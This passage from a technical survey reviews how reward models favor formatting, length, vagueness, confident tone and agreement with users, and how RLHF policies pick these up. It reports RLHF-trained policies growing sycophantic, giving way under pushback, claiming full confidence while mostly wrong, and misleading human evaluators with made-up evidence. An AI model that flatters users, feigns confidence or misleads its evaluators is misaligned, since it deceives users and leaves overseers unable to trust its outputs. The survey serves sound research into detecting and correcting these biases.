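The win rates poorly predicted how much each format would grow. The reward model favored bold and lists about equally often, but iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold by about 100 and the odds of a list by about 3.4. This may be because the reward model gave bold a larger bonus, which a win rate does not measure. Zhang and colleagues noticed that bold tended to dominate when they planted both formats in equal amounts, so they used twice as many list pairs.

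The experiment has no iterative or PPO run with an untampered reward model, so it can't show how much of the growth came from the planted pairs. Heavy formatting can evidently develop without them, though. Zhang and colleagues list two policies that other groups had trained from the same starting model, with reward models built on more preference data. One, trained with iterative DPO, used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other, trained with PPO, used bold in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%.

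It is unclear how much the answers improved. The iterative DPO policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10% to 33%, but the correction doesn't account for formatting, and the judge, GPT-4, favored bold text in nine out of ten test pairs. Scores on two math tests and a coding test changed by less than four points.

### Five traits checked against human choices

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models for five traits:

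- length, meaning wordiness that adds little substance
- structure, mainly the use of lists instead of prose
- jargon, or technical terms that the answer doesn't need
- sycophancy, which here means validating the user's opinion and echoing their wording
- vagueness, or many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

Bharadwaj and colleagues built 100 counterfactual pairs per trait with the double-rewrite method from *RATE*, using GPT-4o to add each trait and then remove it. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and for vagueness they used research questions about language processing.

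Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. (For vagueness, the judges were three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise.) Let mᵢ be 1 if the model chooses the version with the trait in pair i and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ record the human majority's choice in the same way. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - h_i|$$

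Skew is how often the model picks the version with the trait, and miscalibration is how often its pick differs from the majority's. A model can match people's overall rate and still have high miscalibration if it picks the version with the trait in different pairs than people do. Miscalibration is at least as large as the difference between the model's skew and people's. Any miscalibration above that minimum comes from disagreements that cancel out across pairs, so it gives a policy no consistent incentive to add the trait.

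The four reward models in the study had all learned from the Skywork collection of preference data. On average they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, but the pattern varied by trait:

- They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and miscalibration was only 12.6%.
- They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.
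- They chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.
- They chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did.
- They chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, yet miscalibration was 40.6%.

The results for length and vagueness are more worrying than the result for jargon, because the reward models favored both traits while people tended to reject them. Miscalibration was higher for jargon than for length, at over 50%, but the reward models preferred the response with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is almost no preference either way. They were miscalibrated because they didn't penalize jargon as people do, and that gives a policy little reason to use more of it.

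Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judges. The judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who replaced one of the reward models with an LLM judge could therefore introduce a preference for sycophancy that the reward model didn't have.

The human votes are an unreliable standard for any single pair. On length, the average agreement was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so the three judges were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Three people guessing between two answers would be unanimous one time in four, although these judges could also call a tie, which made unanimity less likely. Even a perfect reward model would therefore have shown some miscalibration. The overall rates are more trustworthy because they average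 over about 90 pairs per trait.

### Looking for the cause in the preference data

To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The result for structure fits the simple explanation that people like structured answers and reward models learn this from the labels. Jargon is harder to explain, because the labels slightly favor it in ordinary pairs, but people mostly rejected it in the counterfactual ones. This is likely because technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to reward the terms themselves, and would then fail to penalize them when they add nothing.

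Imbalances in the labels don't fully explain the reward models' preferences. Length and vagueness had about the same correlations with the labels in the training sample as with people's choices in the counterfactual pairs. In those pairs, people leaned toward shorter and more specific answers, while the reward models favored longer and vaguer ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't train a new reward model on data without the imbalances, so their evidence is correlational. The pairs that Zhang and colleagues planted do test causation, for bold text and lists.

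### Correcting the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried counterfactual data augmentation. They selected training pairs in which neither answer had the trait and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They further trained each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per trait, keeping the originally preferred answer as the winner. The table shows the average changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

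| | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with nearly all of the drop coming from vagueness and jargon, while RewardBench scores stayed about the same. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models ended up slightly further from human choices, though these changes are within the margin of error. The models hadn't favored either trait more than people did, but the new examples still taught them to mark both down.

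Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy, so their study can't show that optimizing against these reward models would make a policy vaguer or wordier, or that the corrected models would prevent this. Predicting either outcome would also require knowing how rewards differ among the policy's own responses, which can't be measured on pairs written by GPT-4o.

### When a format preference is an error

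Zhang and colleagues consider a reward model unbiased if it picks the formatted version half the time, while Bharadwaj and colleagues consider it unbiased if it picks that version as often as people do. A reward model that chooses structured answers 89.5% of the time is heavily biased by the first standard but unbiased by the second.

Whether a list is appropriate depends on the request, whereas a false statement is false whatever the user asked for. A numbered list suits a request for five countries that start with S, one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, but bullet points would be bizarre in a letter of condolence. The right win rate for lists therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and a reward model could score exactly 50% by favoring lists only where they don't belong.

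It isn't clear how well reward models take the prompt into account when scoring formatting. *SteerRM* (2026) examines them with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. One feature responds to the markers for bold text in passages as different as a house advertisement and an introduction to two employees. Such features appear in the early layers and carry over from one reward model to another. Later layers could still weigh the formatting against the prompt, so the finding doesn't show that reward models ignore the prompt.

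Style preferences also vary among groups of people. *What's In My Human Feedback?* compares seven preference datasets and finds that Reddit users like informality and jokes, while the annotators of two other datasets dislike them. A reward model that accurately learned one group's preferences could therefore look biased to another group.

The operators of Chatbot Arena regard style as a real part of what people want, but they also report it separately. When they controlled for length and Markdown in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the ranking of models changed. Arena, as the site now calls itself, does this by adding length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements to its Bradley–Terry model of the votes. In a later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for length was 0.238, compared with 0.020 for lists, 0.014 for bold and −0.004 for emojis. Much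 of the apparent human liking for bold may therefore be a liking for the longer answers that contain it. (A coefficient and a win rate aren't directly comparable, since even a small bonus for bold would decide most contests between otherwise identical answers.)

Cases in which a person rejected the more elaborate answer can reveal clear errors in a reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects Arena votes for the shorter of two answers where the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that favors the longer answer in such a pair contradicts the human vote. However, the test only detects a bias toward length and formatting, so a reward model that penalized all length and formatting would get a perfect score.

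A style preference is most clearly an error when it overrides accuracy, because the facts can be checked without deciding whether the format suited the request. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

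## Confident tone

A confident tone is a matter of style, but unlike bold text, it implies that the answer is probably right, and researchers can check whether it is. If a reward model scores confident answers higher whether or not they are right, the policy may learn to sound confident even when it is wrong.

### Stated confidence, hedging and calibration

Stated confidence is an explicit estimate, such as "confidence: 9 out of 10" or "I'm 90% sure". Hedging is softer wording, such as "probably" or "I'm not entirely sure, but". Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time. Unlike stated confidence and hedging, calibration can only be measured over many answers.

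The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions as follows.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
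|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 (67%) | 23 points |
| 60% | 4 | 1 (25%) | 35 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 23.3 + 0.4 × 35 = 28 points. This equals the difference between the model's average confidence (78%) and its accuracy (50%) because the model was overconfident in both bins. The error can therefore fall if the model's stated confidence drops, or if its accuracy rises while its stated confidence stays the same.

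Stated confidence can have a low error and still be uninformative. If the model had said 50% every time, its error would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model in the table has an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.5, or chance level, for always saying 50%.

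### The same answer with a different number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed early on that reward models favor high stated confidence. They added a line with a confidence score to each answer in pairs from RewardBench. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. Before each question, they added an instruction to give a score, so that the reward model could interpret the scale.

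In two of the tests, both responses in a pair gave the same answer and differed only in the score. The reward model ArmoRM consistently favored the high score, whether RewardBench marks the answer as better or worse. So did Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO policy that the researchers used as a reward model. In another test, the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one. Both models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

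It is reasonable for a reward model to favor high confidence in the better answers, but an error to favor it in the worse ones too. However, RewardBench's losing answers aren't all false, so high confidence in them isn't always a mistake.

Leng and colleagues tested reward models for this bias to explain overconfidence they had already found in trained policies. They had compared two public chat models with their versions from before preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, most of the trained versions' confidence scores were near the top of the scale, while the earlier versions' scores were more spread out. One of the overconfident policies, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, was also one of the reward models they found to be biased. Its reward could not have been tested before the policy was trained, because a DPO policy's implicit reward is computed from the trained policy itself.

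### What PPO did to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues ran PPO on fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They also tested the reward model from the Llama runs, which consistently favored high confidence scores on the worse answers.

Their plain PPO run used 20,480 ordinary prompts. A second run kept the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Two further runs, PPO-M and PPO-C, corrected the reward in different ways. The table gives Llama's calibration error when it answered without reasoning first, with accuracy in parentheses. Both are percentages. SciQ contains science questions, TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

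| | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with scores requested | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 9.3 (87.3) | 6.8 (91.1) | 9.6 (90.4) | 2.7 (89.8) | 3.2 (90.6) |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 (71.8) | 17.3 (76.4) | 22.2 (77.5) | 12.1 (77.1) | 4.6 (77.0) |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 (41.1) | 42.5 (46.5) | 54.8 (44.1) | 39.9 (47.0) | 34.9 (44.6) |
| GSM8K | 86.1 (12.2) | 88.4 (11.0) | 89.5 (10.5) | 83.9 (11.9) | 80.3 (10.5) |

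Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO made calibration worse, but in their own results Llama's calibration mostly improved. Across six test sets, each run with and without reasoning first, Llama's calibration error fell in nine of twelve cases. Mistral's error without reasoning rose on five of the six test sets, each time by less than two points.

Llama's calibration error mostly fell because its accuracy rose. Accuracy plus calibration error is the highest average confidence a model could have stated, and this sum is close to the true average for a model that is overconfident almost everywhere. By this measure, plain PPO raised Llama's confidence in all twelve cases, by 0.2 to 2.3 points.

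Requesting confidence scores during training had a much larger effect. Calibration error and accuracy then added up to at least 96% in every case, and the calibration error was higher than before PPO in nine of the twelve. In the GSM8K row, the sum was 100% and the AUC was exactly 0.5, so the policy must have claimed full confidence in nearly every answer, though it got about nine in ten wrong.

The covariance formula may explain why the two runs differed. Few responses to ordinary prompts would include a confidence score, so a preference for high scores would have little effect. When the prompt asked for a score, most responses included one, and the reward model could give higher rewards to those with higher scores. Inspecting the reward model would have revealed the same preference before both runs, but the outcome also depended on the prompts.

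### Two corrections

For PPO-M, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on pairs of answers in which one was clearly better. They made a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each answer, then trained the model to prefer the high-confidence version of the better answer and the low-confidence version of the worse one. Afterwards, the model favored low confidence on the worse answers, and its choices between answers without confidence scores hardly changed.

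PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the confidence line from the response and scores what remains, which gives a reward r̂. It then compares r̂ with a running average of past rewards, Δ. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy receives

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad r - \Delta = 2s\,(\hat r - \Delta)$$

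High confidence raises the reward for answers that score above average and lowers it for answers that score below. Full confidence doubles the reward's distance from the average, and zero confidence makes the reward equal to the average regardless of the answer.

Both corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, reduced the calibration error in every row of the table with little loss of accuracy. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Llama scored 8.00 with plain PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

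The corrected confidence wasn't always more informative, however. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C reduced the error from 17.3 to 4.6 points, but the AUC was 0.58 with either method. The policy had mostly become less confident overall. The PPO-C formula also gives the policy little reason to report intermediate confidence. Since the reward is linear in s, a policy that maximizes expected reward should state full confidence when it expects to score above average, and none otherwise. Even a correct answer may score below average if the question is difficult.

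### Wrong answers that people accept

Calibration matters because people rely on a model's answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge whether the choice was right. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people for the first task and 10 computing students for the second, and paid them more for correct judgments.

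The QuALITY policy was trained with PPO against two reward models, one trained on general Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human judgments of similar arguments. In the programming task, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest unit tests.

| | Change in approval | Wrong judgments by evaluators | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
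| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three setups. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the policies misled people far less often.

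These experiments measure how persuasive the policy was. They don't test whether the reward models favored assertive wording or whether the policy hedged less. The programming reward could not respond to tone, yet evaluators accepted more wrong programs after training. Many of those programs passed the evaluators' own tests, and they were harder to read than the wrong programs from before training. On QuALITY, the trained policy argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence.

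The QuALITY result may also say little about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of it to major bugs in the training setup. The policy saw only the beginning of each story, and GPT-4o judged this insufficient to determine the answer for nearly nine in ten questions. The reward models never saw the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed the run that used the general reward model by giving the policy and the reward model the full story. They also switched to a newer base model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

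The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or fix the other two runs. The original researchers replied that they withheld the story to imitate judges who have no time to read a long source. Under that interpretation, the study shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Current reward models and hedging

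*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested confidence expressed as numbers, but people more often express doubt in words. *One Bias After Another* compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on five reward models, four of them recent. The paper treats a direct correct answer as best, a direct wrong answer as worst, and the hedged versions as in between.

The first column of figures in the table below shows how much less often the correct answer beat a direct wrong answer when the correct answer was hedged. The second column uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and shows how often a hedged wrong answer beat the same answer without the hedge.

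| | Drop in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Hedged version of a wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 2.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 2.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 6.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 28.3% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 points | 37.6% |

All four recent models penalized the hedge more than the older one did. The penalty also hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU questions that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly, it favored the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time, and on questions it ranked wrongly, 98.6% of the time. There was one clear exception to the pattern. On PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options, AllenAI-Llama-8B favored the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time. (The test used a single hedging phrase,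 which other expressions of doubt may not match, and removing one direction from the models' internal activity nearly eliminated the penalty.)

A reward model can treat hedging phrases and explicit confidence ratings differently. In a second test, *One Bias After Another* added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the reward models favored higher ratings on questions they got right. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation of the five, at 0.35. But it almost always penalized the hedging phrase, a stronger bias that testing only the ratings would have missed.

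*One Bias After Another* did not examine what policies learn from these reward models, but Lamparth and colleagues later trained a policy against Skywork-Llama-8B. They ran GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps, with four random seeds. The policy's average stated confidence stayed at its starting level of about 80%, and its AUC stayed at about 0.72. Confidence rose only when they added a length penalty.

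The preference measurement came first, and a developer who used it to predict a rise in stated confidence would have been wrong. Hedging could still have changed, because the penalty was for a phrase, while the policy was measured on its stated level of confidence. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general collection, and may have given the policy few occasions to express doubt. The starting model had also already had preference training, so some of the shift may have happened then. Other evidence is scarce. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting reward biases, and none of those works measured the trained policy's confidence.

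Current language models don't hedge enough to warn users about errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones contained a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2% of the time, and hedging predicted errors with an AUC of only 0.56. These rates imply that about 17% of all answers contained a hedge. On questions like these, hedging is common enough for a reward penalty to reduce it noticeably, but the figures can't show whether past reward models caused its current level.

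### When guessing pays

A reward can also encourage overconfidence without favoring a confident tone. Many reasoning models learn from an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess, so training doesn't encourage a policy to abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) changes the rule to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is better than the 0 for "I don't know" only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and about 99% when λ = 100. Setting λ to 0 restores the original incentive to guess every time.

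Penalizing errors can instead teach policies to hedge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, using a judge that compares individual claims. To stop policies from gaming the judge with words such as "possibly" and "appears", the method allows each caption a number of hedges that grows with its length. Each hedge beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by almost 40%.

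## Agreement with the user and flattery

A program can count the words or asterisks in a response without seeing the prompt, but agreement depends on what the user said. The answer "Yes, sugar makes children hyperactive" is always wrong, but it is sycophantic only if the user has just claimed it. A reward model that favors agreement may score this answer higher for users who believe it and the opposite answer higher for users who don't. Its average scores for the two answers could then be equal, and a developer who looked only at those averages would miss the preference.

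"Sycophancy" also covers several behaviors. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for four of them:

- Feedback sycophancy: comments on a poem, argument or math solution become warmer if the user says they like it and harsher if they say they dislike it.
- Answer sycophancy: the assistant moves toward an answer that the user tentatively suggests.
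- Mimicry: the assistant repeats a mistake in the question, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet, without correcting it.
- Giving way: the assistant abandons a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

All five assistants were sycophantic to some degree. When challenged, Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in that feedback.

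### What the preference data rewarded

They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 traits, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each trait φᵢ received a value of +1, 0 or −1, depending on which reply had more of it. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice:

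$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum of named traits, so it works like a small reward model whose weights people can read. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No trait changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an assertive tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. The data also rewarded truthfulness. (The figure for belief-matching adds together two traits, agreement with stated beliefs and with implied ones, because the regression couldn't reliably separate them. This may have helped it outrank traits that count singly.)

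Six points would raise an even chance of winning to 56%, a modest effect that corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.24. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a later comparison of datasets, also found that preferred responses are only slightly more agreeable than rejected ones. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena often reward validation of the user, while another dataset, Community Alignment, often penalizes it.

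In the same comparison, annotators often favored agreement when it was appropriate, for instance when the user's factual claim was true. But a reward model trained on many such choices may learn to reward agreement in general, much as reward models can learn to reward jargon because it often accompanies real expertise.

### Persuasive errors against corrections

Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. The hardest were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The possible replies were a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

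The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it favored the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

The 95% figure probably exaggerates how much the reward model favored agreement. People wrote the brief corrections, which gave no details, whereas each agreeing reply was the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest out of 4,096. A reward model that scored text only on detail and polish would have produced much the same result. The explained corrections are a fairer comparison, though they weren't selected this way either.

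Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each agreeing reply with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment tested whether outsiders could tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. It can't show how people choose when a reply flatters their own opinion.

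### One reward model, different outcomes

To test how optimization affects sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3. They also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 and of an older 52-billion-parameter model trained with a different reward model.

| | Feedback sycophancy | Answer sycophancy | Mimicry |
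|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Claude 2 reward model | rose | fell | fell |
| Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | rose | no rise reported | rose |
| Reinforcement learning, 52B model | rose | rose | no clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose in all three tests. A developer who concluded from the preference data that the reward model favors sycophancy would have been wrong about several of the other results.

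Mimicry is the most puzzling case, because it fell under best-of-N and rose under reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The two tests began from different policies. Best-of-N also selects among replies to the test prompts, while reinforcement learning rewards replies to its own training prompts and changes behavior on the test prompts only through generalization. A reward gap on the test prompts is therefore weak evidence of how reinforcement learning will change behavior on them.

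Another test suggests that the reward model could identify which replies were more honest but gave honesty too little weight. Before each conversation, Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant promised to give them. With it, the same reward model selected replies that were less sycophantic.

The reward model favored truthful replies, but only weakly. Sharma and colleagues had a policy write deliberately sycophantic replies to the hardest misconceptions, then used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096. About 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth.

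Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't be the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models at different stages of training. Giving way when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but it appeared in every model with further training. That training includes imitating written examples as well as preference optimization, so a reward model isn't necessarily the cause. Yao and colleagues also distinguish two sycophantic behaviors with different origins. Earlier studies had found some sycophancy in pretrained models.

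### How annotators' choices become a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues, whose covariance formula gives the direction of change under weak pressure, also worked out when annotators' preferences produce a reward gap. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let y₁ be an answer that agrees with it and y₀ one that corrects it. They call a comparison between one of each a mixed pair, and define the bias statistic for a prompt x as

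$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the log-odds that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these log-odds equal the difference in reward, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀). Averaging over all mixed pairs gives the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, B is exactly this reward gap.

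B averages log-odds, so its sign can differ from what a count of wins would suggest. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time (log-odds of +0.41), while the other 10% endorse something so obviously wrong that they win only 1% of the time (−4.60). Agreeing answers then win 54% of all mixed pairs, but their weighted average log-odds is −0.09. The reward model would score agreement slightly lower on average, and light training would make agreement less common.

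Shapira and colleagues prove that a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement, however often annotators prefer agreement, as long as they don't always prefer it. The reverse can also happen. A developer who only counted how often annotators sided with the user could therefore wrongly predict whether training will increase or decrease agreement.

B is nearly impossible to calculate directly from an ordinary preference dataset, because most pairs receive only one or a few votes and the log-odds of a unanimous vote are infinite. Developers would have to fit a model to the votes, and the reward model is the obvious choice. B is therefore more useful for explaining where a reward gap comes from than for checking data before a reward model exists.

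Real preferences may also not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted win rates for mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

$$\text{reward gap} \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With an average error of 2 percentage points and win rates between 10% and 90%, B must exceed about 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap. This means agreement wins about 56% of the time in a typical pair. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case with four answers in which three of the preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. In that case, B is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07.

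### Why stronger pressure can reverse the direction

Under strong optimization pressure, a few very high scores can matter more than the difference in average score between agreeing answers and corrections, and those high scores can favor either. In one of the counterexamples from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher.

Suppose that half of the base policy's answers agree with the user, and that 5% of the corrections score 5. Corrections then average 0.25, which leaves a gap of 0.75 in favor of agreement. The table shows how often the optimized policy would agree.

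| Optimization | Answers that agree |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| KL-penalized training, β = 0.3 | 53% |
| KL-penalized training, β = 1 | 25% |
| KL-penalized training, β = 2 | 0.7% |
| Best-of-4 | 85% |
| Best-of-32 | 44% |

Light training makes agreement slightly more common, as the average gap predicts, and heavier training almost eliminates it. A developer who stopped a pilot run early could therefore see the opposite trend from the full run.

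Best-of-N follows a different path because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that the frequency of a trait g changes by exactly

$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

where U is the proportion of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one, and the covariance is taken under the base policy. Best-of-4 can make an answer at most four times as likely as before, however high its score. At β = 1, by contrast, KL-penalized training makes the top-scoring corrections 148 times as likely relative to the corrections that score 0. So in this example, best-of-4 would be a poor rehearsal for reinforcement learning with β = 1, since agreement rises under one and falls under the other. This may be part of the reason why mimicry fell under one method and rose under the other in the Claude 2 tests, along with the differences in prompts and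 starting policies.

### Testing the gap as a forecast

Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap on three open reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used question-answering prompts published by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given.

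For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's position and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first and correct the user if necessary. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The reward models favored correction on most prompts. A single average over all prompts could easily have hidden the large minority where they didn't.

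The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. The gap thus predicted the direction of selection among these ordinary answers, although it had been measured on answers that another model wrote to instruction. This is a limited success for inspection, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select answers. The test shows only that the reward model's preference carried over to new answers.

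The evidence on reinforcement learning is much weaker. Shapira and colleagues compared an existing fine-tuned model with an existing PPO version of it, rather than training a policy themselves, and found that the PPO version was more sycophantic on the full set of prompts. They don't claim that the PPO version had been trained against any of the three reward models they inspected. Those reward models favored correction on most prompts, so someone counting prompts would, if anything, have expected sycophancy to fall.

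Another limitation is that the answers were written to instructions. They don't show what a policy would normally write, which a forecast requires, and they aren't counterfactual pairs that differ only in agreement. An instruction to support the user may also make the style warmer or more assertive. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap could reflect such differences, and they didn't control for length or strength of sentiment.

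Agreement is also harmless for some of the prompts, such as one that asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue. The 30% to 40% figure is best read as a sign that positive gaps are common, not as an estimate of how often reward models favor errors.

### Users who rate their own conversations

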